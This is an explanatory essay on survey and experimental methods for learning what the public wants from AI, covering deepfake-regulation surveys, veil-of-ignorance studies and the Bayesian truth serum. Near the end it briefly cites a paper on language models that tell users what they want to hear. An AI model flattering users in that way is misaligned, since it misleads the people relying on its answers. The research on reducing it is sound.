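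Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025), in *Support for deepfake regulation*, tested both ideas with 1,361 people in Switzerland in September 2023. Deepfakes are realistic images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI. On average, participants rated the influence of deepfakes at 3.5 on their own opinions and 4.7 on those of the Swiss population. The difference was 0.77 standard deviations, which is large for a survey of this kind.

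If the participants were typical of the Swiss public, these ratings cannot both be right, because the average influence on "me" should equal the average influence on "the population". Either people overestimate how easily others are swayed, or they underestimate how easily they are swayed themselves. If they underestimate their own susceptibility, a demand for regulation would be more reasonable than it looks, because people who ask for protection for others would need it too.

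People who thought deepfakes had more influence on others were only slightly more supportive of regulation, with a coefficient of 0.07. If this is standardized, as such coefficients usually are, someone whose estimate was one standard deviation higher would be only 0.07 standard deviations more supportive. People who saw greater risks in deepfakes and people who trusted political institutions and journalism also tended to support regulation more. The link with trust fits the insurance motive, because a rule is worth more to someone who believes the institutions behind it will work.

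The connection is hard to measure because many studies subtract the influence a person sees on herself from the influence she sees on others. Rauchfleisch, Jungherr and Wuttke (2025) point out in *Explaining public preferences for regulating Artificial Intelligence in election campaigns* that this can hide differences between people. For example, someone who rates the influence as 1 on herself and 3 on others has the same gap as someone who answers 5 and 7, although the second person sees much more influence on both. Earlier research on fake news found the strongest support for restrictions among people who saw a large influence on both themselves and others. Vogler and colleagues found no such pattern in their whole sample, but an exploratory analysis suggested that it might hold for women, whom deepfake pornography particularly affects.

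People with low opinions of others do not always want more regulation. In *I see a double-edged sword*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,004 Americans about ChatGPT. Respondents tended to think that they could use it more critically, ethically and efficiently than other people could. Those who saw the biggest gap in ability were less supportive of government regulation, but more supportive of teaching people how to use the technology. Perhaps people who consider themselves skilled users expect regulation to take away something they use well, while teaching would improve other people's behaviour without restricting their own.

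Efforts to protect people from manipulative AI content may change how influential they think it is. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,373 Americans about the 2024 presidential election for *The (Un)desirable shield*. They found that warning labels on AI-generated political disinformation made people think it had more influence, both on themselves and on the public. A consultation that opens with examples of manipulative AI content might have a similar effect, leading participants to demand strict limits more often than they otherwise would.

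Someone who asks for strict limits on AI because she thinks others are gullible usually answers sincerely, though her belief about them may be mistaken. She might change her mind if she were told how little most people are swayed, or if she saw evidence that she is swayed as much as anyone.

### Programming a machine in advance

Programming a machine in advance may also make people more cooperative. In experiments published in 2019, Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch had participants repeatedly choose between their own comfort in a car, such as switching on the air conditioning, and the good of an environment they shared with other drivers. Some participants made each choice as it came up, while others programmed a self-driving car in advance to choose for them. Those who programmed the car chose the cooperative option more often.

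De Melo and colleagues attribute this to timing. A driver deciding on the spot focuses more on the immediate reward, while someone writing a program pays more attention to wider goals. Their earlier work supports a closely related explanation, that planning makes people consider the other side's position and rely on norms of fairness. Participants in simple bargaining games acted more fairly when they had to decide in advance what they would do, even though no machine was involved. On this view, the machine matters mainly because it forces people to plan.

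Expectations about others could produce the same result. A conditional cooperator will write a considerate program if they think that everyone else is also programming a car and that people write considerate programs. The program can also make its cooperation conditional, for example by cooperating only while enough of the other cars do, so its owner risks less by starting generously. Social desirability is another possible explanation, because a program records how its author meant to behave. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could tell some programmers that the other players were deciding on the spot, and keep the programs secret from everyone, including the researchers.

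*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* notes that whether involving machines makes people more cooperative depends on the situation, and cites evidence that people act more selfishly in groups that mix humans and machines than in all-human groups. In other experiments, de Melo and colleagues found that people cooperated with machines nearly as much as with humans when the machines displayed emotions such as joy and sadness. These findings do not contradict the car experiments, because programming a machine to act for you is a different task from playing against one.

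What people expect a machine to do seems to matter too. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* tested whether agents built on large language models could overcome people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with humans. Fair agents did, but selfish and altruistic ones did not. People have an obvious reason not to cooperate with a selfish agent. An altruistic one may fail because people can take advantage of it without losing its cooperation. If a developer trained an AI to be generous to everyone because the public asked for that, people might therefore treat it worse than an AI that expected fairness in return.

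## Do people who ask for an impartial AI mean it?

Marius Hobbhahn, Eric Landgrebe and Beth Barnes ran three surveys, published in 2022 and 2023, about who or what should settle moral questions. Each had about 1,000 American respondents. The last is the survey of AI values mentioned earlier, in which respondents most liked an AI that acts for the good of society.

They read about three imaginary systems, all much cleverer than people: a personal assistant, an adviser to the government, and a robot that companies or individuals could buy as an employee. The survey described each as neither good nor evil, but very good at carrying out the intent of its instructions. Respondents then rated five ways of setting those instructions:

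- The company that made the AI decides.
- The AI asks a wide range of people what they prefer.
- The values of the people using the AI decide, and nothing else.
- The AI does what it believes its users would do if they had a very long time to think.
- The AI considers many possible outcomes and does what it believes is best for society.

The researchers asked respondents both how the AI should work and how much they would trust one that worked that way. Letting the company decide came last and did especially badly on trust. Acting for the best societal outcome did well in all three settings. Following users' values did well for the assistant and the robot but poorly for the government adviser.

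Respondents may have been distinguishing between private life, where people can follow their own values, and public policy, where they should not impose them. But "the people using the AI" also refers to the respondent herself when the AI is a personal assistant, and to an official when it is a government adviser. Someone who only wanted AIs to do what she wants would give the same pattern of answers.

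The answers to the two wordings are a little evidence that people were not just repeating a respectable phrase. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko's experiment suggested that asking what is "acceptable" can lead respondents to report what they think society's view is, and "should" may do the same. Asking respondents how much they would trust an AI is closer to asking for their own reaction, and the best societal outcome did well on that question too. However, few respondents can have arrived with settled views, because people in the first four trial runs misunderstood what the AIs were and the researchers had to keep rewriting the descriptions.

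### Trusting a procedure or the people who run it

A respondent can support an AI that does what is "best for society" while assuming that it will agree with her about what is best. The first of the three surveys, which was not about AI, suggests that many people make this assumption. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe, whom Barnes supervised, asked whether seven ways of settling moral disagreements would lead to good social policy. The seven were democracy, world-class experts, maximising happiness, maximising consent, agreement among friends and family, thinking for a long time, and debate between well-intentioned experts.

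Most respondents liked most of these procedures. Support was higher when they imagined a future society where everyone was brilliant, well educated and well intentioned. It fell if that society came to the opposite moral view from the respondent's own, and fell further if the disagreement was about abortion. Even then, respondents on average favoured every procedure except asking friends and family.

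That looks like a real commitment to accepting other people's conclusions, although the vast majority of respondents also expected the procedures to produce results a bit closer to their own views. The more a person expected this of a procedure, the more she tended to support it. The correlations were all below 0.5, so the expectation accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in support (0.5² = 0.25). Respondents were also judging an imaginary society, where it is easier to accept defeat on abortion than in their own.

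In their follow-up survey, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tried to make this support disappear. It weakened when they said the decision-makers had different political or moral views from the respondent, and when they reminded respondents that people have flaws. It fell much further when they repeated the description of the ideal future society but replaced its human decision-makers with "benevolent AIs".

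A respondent who likes democracy less when the voters hold other moral views was partly endorsing the voters, since democracy is meant for people who disagree. She may still be sincere, because someone who values a procedure for leading to good decisions can reasonably expect people with bad values to use it badly. But her support then depends on her beliefs about others, and a developer who reads it as support for the procedure itself will overestimate how well it would survive a result she dislikes. *Reflection mechanisms as an alignment target*, a workshop paper on the first two surveys, concludes that the support is robust in standard settings and weaker under adversarial questions.

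The drop in support for AI decision-makers is harder to interpret. The survey stipulated that the AIs were as clever, well educated and well intentioned as the future humans, but respondents may not have believed this, or they may have thought that AIs should not govern people however good they are. Either way, the drop seems at odds with the later survey, in which respondents gave their best ratings to an AI that works out for itself what is good for society. One explanation is that all five options in the later survey involved an AI acting on instructions, so respondents could not choose a human decision-maker. They could have thought that an AI pursuing society's good was the best option listed and still not wanted it in charge.

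The AIs in the surveys were imaginary, so a respondent is unlikely to have overstated her view to offset other people's. The other four readings of her answer are all possible. Endorsing the good of society required no sacrifice from her and might have made her feel good about herself. She may also have wanted to add a condition, such as that other companies' AIs follow the same instruction, but had no way to do so.

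In the follow-up survey, the researchers also reminded some respondents to answer truthfully, which hardly changed their answers. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe take this as a sign that people had already been truthful. This is a weak test, because people can ignore a reminder without consequence. Researchers have stronger methods, such as paying people for truthful answers. And a respondent who repeats society's view, or who flatters herself, may believe she is already telling the truth.

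### Choosing a rule before knowing whom it helps

One way to find out whether people want impartiality is to remove their incentive to favour themselves. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose the principles of a just society as if behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not. They could not then favour themselves, because they would not know which principles would benefit them.

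Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tried this on principles for an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 people in Britain for five online studies. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees for a bonus of up to £1.50. The researchers randomly assigned players to four fields, some dense with trees and some sparse. Each participant had to choose the rule an AI would follow when helping with the harvest. Under the "prioritarian" rule, it helped the players who started with the least. Under the "maximising" rule, it collected as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields.

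Participants in the control group knew which field was theirs when they chose, while those behind the veil found out afterwards. The other three players were computer programs, although in most of the studies participants believed they were people.

The table uses invented numbers to show what is at stake.

| Field | Trees without help | Trees if the AI helps the worst-off | Trees if the AI maximises the total |
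|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsest | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Sparse | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| Dense | 16 | 16 | 26 |
| Densest | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Average | 12 | 15 | 17 |

A selfish participant who knows her field picks whichever rule helps her, so a selfish control group would split evenly. Behind the veil, she has a one in four chance of getting each field. She would get an average of 15 trees if the AI helps the worst-off (the prioritarian rule) and 17 if it maximises the total, so she would choose maximising unless she is cautious enough to give up two trees on average to avoid ending up with only four. Someone who chooses the prioritarian rule behind the veil is therefore either cautious or concerned about fairness.

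The next table gives the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of each outcome behind the veil with the odds in the control group. A ratio of 1 means no difference. "Kept her choice" covers only participants who would have gained by changing their choice once they had a new field.

| Study | People analysed | What was different | Chose to help the worst-off | Mentioned fairness | Kept her choice |
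|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | Basic version | 9.3 | 2.2 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 776 | Larger repeat of the first | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 707 | Participants harvested trees in a live game | 2.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 213 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| 5 | 196 | Rules labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No clear difference | 2.4 | No clear difference |

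A chart in *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023) shows that almost 75% of people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, or odds of about 3 to 1. At those odds, an odds ratio of 2.6 would put the control group at about 54%, and a ratio of 9.3 would put it at about 24%. These conversions are rough because the published ratios also account for which field each control participant had. The larger studies found smaller effects, and the first study's estimate is very uncertain, since the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 37.6.

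### Fairness or caution?

Weidinger and colleagues argue that fairness drove the choices more than caution did. They asked participants to explain their choices, and raters who did not know each person's group noted whether the explanation mentioned fairness or equality. In the first study, mentions of fairness predicted choices behind the veil with a score of 51% on a measure of fit from 0 to 100%, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5% for political views.

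The comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because participants explained their choices after making them. Someone who has just told an AI to help the most disadvantaged players can easily cite fairness, whatever her real motive, and Wu's participants confidently defended chatbot replies they had rejected. Answers about general attitudes to risk are not tied so directly to the choice. The version with unlabelled rules provides better evidence. In that version, the veil had no clear effect on what people chose, but those behind it still mentioned fairness more often, so their explanations were not simply a by-product of their choices.

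The version with bots is evidence that caution influenced participants' choices. Participants knew that no other person would gain or lose, and the veil still made them more likely to choose the prioritarian rule. They may have been protecting themselves in case they got a sparse field, or answering out of habit as though people were involved. Some talked about fairness towards the bots, though less often than participants in the second study talked about fairness towards supposed humans. In an earlier experiment that Weidinger and colleagues cite, Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch found that people behind a veil gave more priority to the worst-off when their decision affected others than when it affected only themselves. Caution seems to explain part of the choice, and concern for others part of the rest.

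### What happened when participants knew their position

After the harvest, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a new field and asked which rule they would choose for another round. The most informative participants were those whose first choice had helped them but would now put them at a disadvantage. The second study had enough participants for the researchers to report results for each rule separately.

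| First choice | Kept it against her interest, behind the veil | Kept it against her interest, control group |
|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off | 66% | 30% |
| Maximise the total | 29% | 33% |

Part of the gap between 66% and 30% would appear even if the veil changed nobody's mind. In the control group, selfish people in sparse fields choose the prioritarian rule because they gain from it, then drop it when they get a dense field. Behind the veil, selfish people have less reason to choose the rule, so a larger share of those who choose it believe in it.

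A rough calculation suggests that this is not the whole explanation. In the control group, 30% of the people who chose the prioritarian rule in a sparse field kept it in a dense one, so at most 30% of everyone who started in a sparse field was willing to choose it both times. Behind the veil, 66% of those who chose the rule kept it. Weidinger and colleagues report that a majority of the veil group chose it. If half did, 33% of the group was willing to keep it despite losing by it, and if three quarters did, about 50% was. The veil therefore probably made some people more willing to put the worst-off first, but the gain could be anywhere from a few percentage points to about 20, and only 96 people behind the veil stood to lose by keeping their choice.

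People might also have kept their first choice to appear consistent. If that were the main reason, the veil should have had the same effect on those who chose to maximise the total, and it did not. But switching was easier for maximisers. A maximiser who moves to a sparse field can adopt a rule that helps her and also sounds kinder, whereas someone who chose to help the disadvantaged and then moves to a dense field has to abandon them to help herself. The second round was also hypothetical, so participants who stood by their principle gave up no money, as in the surveys.

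When participants knew they were playing with bots, the veil had no clear effect on whether they kept their choice. We would expect this if people had chosen the prioritarian rule to protect themselves, since they no longer needed protection once they knew their field. But that study was much smaller than the second and third, so it may also have been too small to detect a weaker effect.

### Does the veil uncover a view or create one?

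In the first harvesting round, each participant's answer alone decided which rule the AI would follow, both in the control group and behind the veil, so nobody had a reason to answer strategically. A single AI served the whole group, so participants didn't have to guess which rule other people's AIs would follow. The researchers also told participants that the other players would never find out who had decided, so the researchers were the only people participants might have wanted to impress.

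A control participant who told the AI to work in her own field was selfish but sincere. Participants behind the veil answered a different question, about what they would want if they did not know who they were. Their answers may well be fairer, but they are not necessarily closer to what people want, so they do not correct hers. Support for impartiality seems most like a person's own view among those who chose a rule behind the veil and kept it afterwards, though even they may have formed that view during the game.

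The unlabelled version gives this worry some support. Participants saw bar charts of what each player would get under either rule, as others had, but no description of the rule in words. Without that description, the veil no longer clearly changed their choice. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need language to reason about morality. Participants who read the description may also have inferred from the word "disadvantaged" which answer was the decent one. Gabriel and McKee write that people behind the veil preferred to help the worst-off in all five versions. If so, the control group in this version may have preferred it nearly as often, and with 196 participants the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

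Some evidence suggests that people behind the veil draw on views they already have. Kurschilgen, in *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile* ("moral awareness polarises judgements of fairness"), asked some participants in a laboratory experiment to state their moral views from behind a veil. They became less selfish but disagreed more about what was fair, as each moved towards the ideal they already held. Knowing what their peers had chosen did not reduce this disagreement. If the veil simply led people to give a respectable answer, their views should have moved closer together. This is a mixed result for developers, because people who become less selfish may still disagree about what an AI should do.

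Other ways of removing self-interest lead to different answers. An experimenter can ask someone to act as a planner who divides money among strangers and gets no share, whereas a person behind a veil of ignorance still has something to lose. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) review such work in *Empirical research on ethical preferences* and conclude that people's preferences behind a veil do not match their preferences as planners. Both positions are impartial, so impartiality alone does not determine what a person will ask for.

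Schokkaert and Tarroux also find that many people reject a basic principle behind priority for the worst-off, that moving money from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement as long as the richer person doesn't end up the poorer of the two. They warn that a majority will not necessarily support policies that put the worst-off first. People care a great deal about what causes differences in income. In the harvesting game, a player got a dense field by luck alone. Participants might have been less willing to send the AI elsewhere if that player had earned the field or paid for the AI. Participants also had only two rules to choose from. In earlier experiments on dividing income, Norman Frohlich and colleagues found support for a compromise that guarantees everyone a minimum and then aims for a high total.

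In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Weidinger and Gabriel describe their studies as a proof of concept with a relatively small group of online participants in Britain. They do not think such experiments should determine an AI's principles on their own, because choosing those principles requires democratic legitimacy. A national consultation would also have to use a weaker veil of ignorance, because its respondents already know whether they are rich, disabled or good with computers and can only imagine not knowing.

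### Why another veil favoured the greater number

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) seems to have found the opposite. In seven experiments with 6,261 participants, veil-of-ignorance reasoning made people more willing to do whatever produced the most good overall, even at someone's expense.

Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) used a two-stage design in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, which they illustrate with the footbridge dilemma. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth off a bridge into its path. Participants first imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six and said what they would want the decision-maker to do, purely for their own sake. They would have a 5 in 6 chance of living if the decision-maker pushed and a 1 in 6 chance if not. Next they judged the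 ordinary version of the dilemma, with no veil of ignorance. They approved of pushing more often than people who had gone straight to the ordinary version.

The disagreement with the harvesting game is partly an old one between Rawls, who expected people behind the veil to protect the worst-off, and the economist John Harsanyi, who expected them to choose the highest overall return. But most of it disappears because only the harvesting game makes people choose between the two principles.

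| Choice | Worst result under each option | Protecting the worst-off favours | The highest total favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push someone off the footbridge? | Death either way | Neither | Pushing |
| Ventilator for a 65-year-old or a 25-year-old? | Death at 25, or death at 65 | The younger patient | The younger patient |
| AI help for sparse or dense fields? | A very small harvest, or a larger one | The sparse fields | The dense fields |

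In the footbridge dilemma, someone dies whichever option is chosen, so a person who cares only about the worst result has no reason to prefer either one, and the choice depends on how many people die. Someone can choose to save more people here and still give priority to the worst-off when those two aims conflict.

The instructions differed too. Participants in the footbridge study read the exact odds and had to think selfishly, which encouraged them to maximise their chances. Those in the harvesting game learned only that they did not yet know their field, and nobody told them what to care about. The 2019 experiments also measured the judgement people made after the veil exercise, whereas Weidinger's main result is the choice people made behind the veil.

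Huang and her colleagues tested whether the exercise worked merely by making people calculate. In one experiment with 735 participants, a self-driving car had to kill either its passenger or nine pedestrians. Behind the veil, participants had a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger. A comparison group did a similar calculation, but with a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger. The veil group was later more approving of cars that save the most lives. This result bears on the earlier finding that people approve of impartial cars they would not buy, although here too participants only gave a judgement and did not have to ride in such a car. The reversed odds might have made the comparison group more protective of passengers, but Huang and her colleagues report in their 2019 paper that anchoring on an earlier answer cannot explain their findings.

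The 2021 paper also reports two later studies of the ventilator dilemma. A 65-year-old has arrived at a hospital just before a 25-year-old, and there is one ventilator left. Whoever gets it will live to 80. Participants behind the veil imagined having an even chance of being either patient, so saving the younger one gave them an expected 27.5 more years of life (half of 55), compared with 7.5 (half of 15) for saving the older. Both studies took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, the first with 414 participants and the second, a replication, with 1,276. In both, the exercise made people more willing to save the younger patient. The effect was greatest among older participants, who opposed this without the exercise and favoured it afterwards.

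Before the exercise, older participants could have defended "first come, first served" as a principle that ignores age. The change suggests that they supported it partly because of whom it helped, perhaps without noticing. A respondent who asks for an AI that treats everyone alike might have a similar bias if equal treatment suits her.

Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings support consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. But people can approve of a sacrifice without caring about everyone equally. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, found that people who approved of such sacrifices identified less with humanity as a whole and had more egocentric attitudes. Their study compares different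 people, so it does not show that a veil makes anyone more egocentric. It does mean that greater approval for pushing the man off the bridge is poor evidence of greater concern for others.

An experimenter could test how much the instructions matter by rerunning the harvesting game and telling some participants that they have a one in four chance of getting each field and should think only of themselves. If those participants switched to maximising the total harvest, then a developer that used a veil to consult the public would influence which principle people chose by how it described the veil.

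## Which survey methods can tell sincere answers from strategic ones?

Survey researchers have several ways to get truer answers than they would by asking directly. Most are designed for people who hide something embarrassing or answer carelessly, and few for people who want to sway the result, so a developer has to choose a method that addresses the distortion she suspects.

### Hiding each answer in a list

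A list experiment reduces social desirability bias by hiding individual respondents' answers to a sensitive question. Researchers randomly split the sample in half. People in one half read a few harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. People in the other half do the same with one sensitive statement added. Both halves should agree with about the same number of harmless statements on average, so the difference between their averages estimates the share who agree with the sensitive one.

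Suppose the sensitive statement is "My AI assistant should put my interests ahead of strangers' interests." People who read four harmless statements agree with 2.10 of them on average, and people who read those four plus the sensitive one agree with 2.45. The difference is 0.35, so about 35% agree with the sensitive statement. If only 22% of a third group admit this view when asked directly, about 13% of people were hiding it.

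This privacy makes the estimate much less precise, because people also differ in how many harmless statements they agree with. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, then 500 people in each half give a standard error of

√(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.063,

or 6.3 percentage points. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 47%. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, reviewed 30 years of list experiments and found that the bias they measure is often below 10 points and sometimes negligible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point bias, a researcher would need about 1,700 people in each of the three groups. Many list experiments are too small to detect the bias they are looking for.

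The method also assumes that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people count the others. In a list experiment on anti-immigrant feeling, left-wing respondents gave lower counts when the list included immigrants, which would imply that a negative share of them disliked immigrants. They had probably lowered their counts to distance themselves from the statement.

People may also hide opposite views. In some groups it is embarrassing to want an AI that favours its owner, and in others it may sound naive to want one that doesn't. If people in both groups misreport their views, the two biases can cancel out in the average, so researchers have to estimate each group's bias separately, which requires even larger samples.

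A list experiment cannot detect strategic answers. A respondent who exaggerates to push the estimate towards impartiality can leave the sensitive statement out of the count she reports as easily as she can answer a direct question falsely. Someone who repeats society's view or flatters herself will also treat the statement the same way in her count as she would if asked openly.

### Paying for accurate guesses about other people

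To find out whether respondents base their answers on society's view, a researcher first needs to know what they think that view is. She can ask them to guess what share of other respondents will want an impartial AI, and pay a bonus to anyone who comes within five percentage points. The bonus gives respondents a reason to set aside what they would like to be true.

Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber published a version for measuring social norms in 2013. Participants read about an action and rate how socially appropriate it is, from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate". They earn a bonus if their rating matches the most common one in their session. A participant who finds an action acceptable but expects others to condemn it earns more by condemning it too. Krupka and Weber used these ratings to help explain why people share more money in some versions of the dictator game than in others.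 The 2026 experiments in which participants rated ways for a language model to divide £10 used the same kind of payment to measure what people think society expects of AI.

When a game rewards participants only for matching each other's ratings, they may settle on whichever rating stands out. If everyone expects the others to choose the most high-minded rating, they will all choose it, even if nobody holds that view. The result is then a good measure of what people think they are supposed to say, but a poor measure of what they think others privately want. Paying participants to guess correctly how others answered for themselves avoids this problem, because the guesses are checked against actual answers.

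Neither kind of payment shows why a person's guess about others resembles her own answer. In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Those who agreed gave higher estimates of how many others would agree. Robyn Dawes later argued that it can be reasonable to estimate other people's views from one's own, since one's own view is a sample of one from the population. So if people who want an impartial AI also expect others to want one, they may have adopted the view they think others hold, or they may have inferred others' views from their own.

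Asking people to predict others' answers can also change their own. Schoenegger and Verheyen found weak evidence of this in a 2022 experiment, *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*. It is safer to ask for predictions after people have given their own answers, or to ask different people.

### Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec, an economist at MIT, published the "Bayesian truth serum", a method that pays people for honest answers to questions only they can answer. It uses the link between people's own views and their guesses about others' views. Each respondent chooses an option and forecasts what share of respondents will choose each one. Answers that turn out to be more common than the group forecast earn more.

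The score has two parts. The first, the information score, depends on the answer a respondent gives:

information score = log(actual share choosing the answer ÷ average forecast of that share).

The logarithm is the natural one, and the average is a geometric mean, which means multiplying the n forecasts together and taking the nth root. The second part rewards accurate forecasts. For each option, the researcher calculates

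actual share × log(respondent's forecast ÷ actual share)

and adds up the results. A perfect forecast scores 0 and any other scores less. The respondent's total is her information score plus her forecast score, which the researcher can multiply by a constant to give it more or less weight. With equal weights, the totals of all respondents add up to zero.

Suppose a survey asks whether an AI assistant should be impartial or loyal to its owner. People who want an impartial AI make up 40% of respondents and forecast an even split. The other 60% want a loyal AI and forecast that only 30% will choose "impartial". If everyone answers honestly, the average forecasts are

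impartial: 0.5^0.4 × 0.3^0.6 = 0.368

loyal: 0.5^0.4 × 0.7^0.6 = 0.612.

"Impartial" was more common than the group forecast (40% against 36.8%), and "loyal" was slightly less common (60% against 61.2%).

| | Wants an impartial AI | Wants a loyal AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents | 40% | 60% |
| Forecast for "impartial" | 50% | 30% |
| Information score | log(0.40 ÷ 0.368) = +0.083 | log(0.60 ÷ 0.612) = −0.020 |
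| Forecast score | −0.020 | −0.023 |
| Total | +0.063 | −0.042 |

Someone who wanted a loyal AI would have earned more by answering "impartial", but she had no reason to expect this. She thought that 70% of people agreed with her. She also knew that those who disagreed would make lower forecasts for "loyal", which would pull the average forecast down to about 63%. She therefore expected "loyal" to be surprisingly common and to score log(0.70 ÷ 0.63), or about +0.10, while "impartial" would score about −0.15. The person who wanted an impartial AI reasoned in the same way and expected about +0.26 for her honest answer and −0.17 for the other. (These figures treat each person's forecast as certain. Allowing for doubt changes the amounts but not which answer she expects to pay more.)

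A respondent only has to think that her view is more common than people with other views believe it is, not that most people agree with her.

### What the truth-telling result assumes

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists four assumptions behind Prelec's theorem:

- Before considering their own opinions, all respondents have the same beliefs about how opinion might divide.
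- Respondents with the same opinion draw the same conclusions from it about everyone else.
- Once the true division of opinion is known, one person's opinion says nothing further about another's.
- The group is so large that no single answer affects the shares.

Under these assumptions honesty is an equilibrium, so a respondent who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest herself. The theorem does not guarantee this if she expects them to lie.

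There are also other equilibria, and *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that some dishonest ones give respondents at least as high a score as honesty. For example, if everyone who wants a loyal AI answered "impartial", everyone who wants an impartial one answered "loyal", and all of them reversed their forecasts to match, each person would get exactly the same score as before. Nobody is likely to organise such a swap in a public survey, but it shows that the formula can only reward a pattern of answers and forecasts, so the researcher has to assume the pattern came from honest people.

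The second assumption is plainly false for most surveys, because people who agree with each other often make very different forecasts. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), which proposes an alternative method, reports no known situation in which it is reasonable to assume that people share beliefs after forming their opinions. The Bayesian truth serum might still work well enough in practice, since it depends mainly on people who hold a view expecting it to be more common than other people do.

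Two further limits matter for questions about AI values. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) cites Prelec's point that the advantage of honesty shrinks towards zero when respondents already know how opinion divides, or when they give the same answer for different reasons. If a survey begins by publishing how earlier respondents answered, people no longer need to use their own opinions as evidence of what others think, and the serum gives honest answers little advantage. The second limit could also apply, since people may ask for an impartial AI for at least five different reasons.

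The sycophancy paper uses the serum's scores as a reward in training language models not to tell users what they want to hear. In one group of training answers, the models all chose the same option but forecast some disagreement, and the group received high scores. The same could happen in a survey. If everyone repeats a fashionable principle but forecasts that only 80% will, each respondent gets an information score of log(1 ÷ 0.8) = +0.22, even if none of them holds that view.

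### How the serum has performed

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method with questions for which they could detect false answers. They showed 133 people 72 names and terms, a third of them invented, and asked which ones they recognised. Some participants earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. In the serum groups, the third of participants with the highest scores won $25 each, while in the other groups a random third won the same amount.

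| | Invented items "recognised" without the serum | With the serum |
|---|---|---|
| No payment for claiming to recognise items | 20% | 14% |
| 10 cents for each item | 42% | 14% |

The serum fully cancelled the effect of the bribe, and participants still recognised about as many real items as the group with no incentives. In another experiment, people who had signed a solemn oath to tell the truth claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items when exaggeration paid, compared with 21% for people whose pay depended on the serum.

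Participants in these studies read that an MIT professor had invented a scoring method that rewards honesty, and this claim alone might have discouraged them from lying. To check, Weaver and Prelec gave 27 people the payments without any explanation. These participants claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on, so they seem to have learned from the payments themselves. But the group was very small, and the researchers fixed the scores in advance using earlier participants' answers.

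The threat of detection is harder to rule out as an explanation in a much larger test. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), had 3,854 people flip a coin five times in private and paid them a cent for each head they reported. Honest reports should have been 50% tails. The control group reported 43% tails and the serum group 47%, so the serum removed a little over half of the dishonesty. But the theorem cannot explain this improvement, since an honest person learns nothing about other people's flips from her own. Participants had read that researchers could score how truthful they were, and that may have been enough to make them more honest. In a similar experiment with dice, showing participants the score for each possible answer made no significant further difference.

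Opinions are harder to check than coin flips, and the results for the Bayesian truth serum are worse there. Schoenegger and Verheyen tried to replicate an earlier finding that the serum changes answers to the kinds of questions psychologists and philosophers ask, such as whether torture is ever permissible. They planned for 700 British participants and found no significant difference between the answers of people paid through the serum and those of people paid a flat fee.

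Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, tested whether the serum makes people admit to unpopular opinions. They asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." They expected the serum to raise agreement, but agreement fell from 25.0 to about 23.0 on a scale of 10 to 50, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. Paying some participants a bonus halfway through, to show that the scheme was real, made no detectable difference.

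Neville and Williams suggest that the serum may have made people more anxious to give respectable answers, because they knew researchers would be scoring them. Alternatively, the researchers may have been wrong about which answers were insincere. Young, well-educated participants may agree without much thought that younger workers are more productive, then disagree once they have a reason to think harder. The serum failed under the first explanation and worked under the second, and the data don't show which is right. Similarly, if the serum lowered support for impartiality in a survey on AI values, a researcher could not tell from the fall alone whether the answers had become more honest.

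*Incentives in surveys* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic, 2022), a large survey experiment on health and happiness, found that the serum had no effect on ordinary questions. But when researchers had already filled in an answer to a question about well-being, the serum made people less likely to keep it. The serum might therefore help when a developer asks people to correct an AI's draft answers, since pre-selected answers influenced people in the algorithm-training experiment described earlier.

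### Why the serum cannot cancel a wish to change policy

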